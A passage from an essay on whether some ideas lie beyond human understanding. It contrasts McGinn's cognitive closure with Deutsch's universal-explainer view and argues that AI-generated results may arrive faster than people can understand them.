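All this evidence concerns ideas that people have managed to learn, or may learn soon. Some philosophers think there are ideas people could never grasp, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher.

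Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that people may never be able to understand some theories. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, and lessons wouldn't help. McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds, which also evolved, are exempt from such limits.

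His example was consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that we cannot form the concept of that property. We learn only about our experiences by looking inward, and only about cells by studying the brain from outside. A different kind of mind might find the explanation easy.

Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with monkeys because a monkey understands neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute McGinn, because people who can ask a question can't necessarily follow the answer.

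In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being can understand. He bases this partly on the fact that a simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more advanced one can. He concludes that a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that we can add to both with paper, machines or perhaps changes to our brains.

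The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. With enough paper, a person could work through every calculation in AlphaZero's network by hand and arrive at its move without knowing why the move was good. Deutsch's claim is about explanation, so the universality of computers doesn't establish it. He relies more on the record of science, in which people have come to understand things as strange as quantum mechanics. That record is impressive, but it can't include anything people failed to understand.

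The Riemann proof doesn't settle the question, but any obstacle to understanding it lies in how many pieces it has and how they fit together. Lean builds every definition from simpler ones and every argument from small logical steps, and a trained mathematician can follow any one of them. Deutsch would call such an obstacle a shortage of memory, which tools can relieve. McGinn's kind of closure would be more likely to appear in an idea that nobody could state in terms people already have, like the reasoning behind the engineered microbe.

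An idea that people could never understand would be very hard to recognise. If people had studied a theory for fifty years without understanding it, McGinn could say that they were incapable of understanding it, and Deutsch could say that they needed more time.

People deciding whether to act on an idea will usually run out of time to understand it long before they reach the limit of what they can understand. Suppose AI systems produce a result as difficult as the Riemann proof every six weeks, and a team of experts needs two years to digest each one. Keeping up would take 17 or 18 teams working in parallel, or more than 170 if the systems became ten times as fast. Even if people could eventually understand every result, they would have to decide whether to use most of them before anyone had done so.
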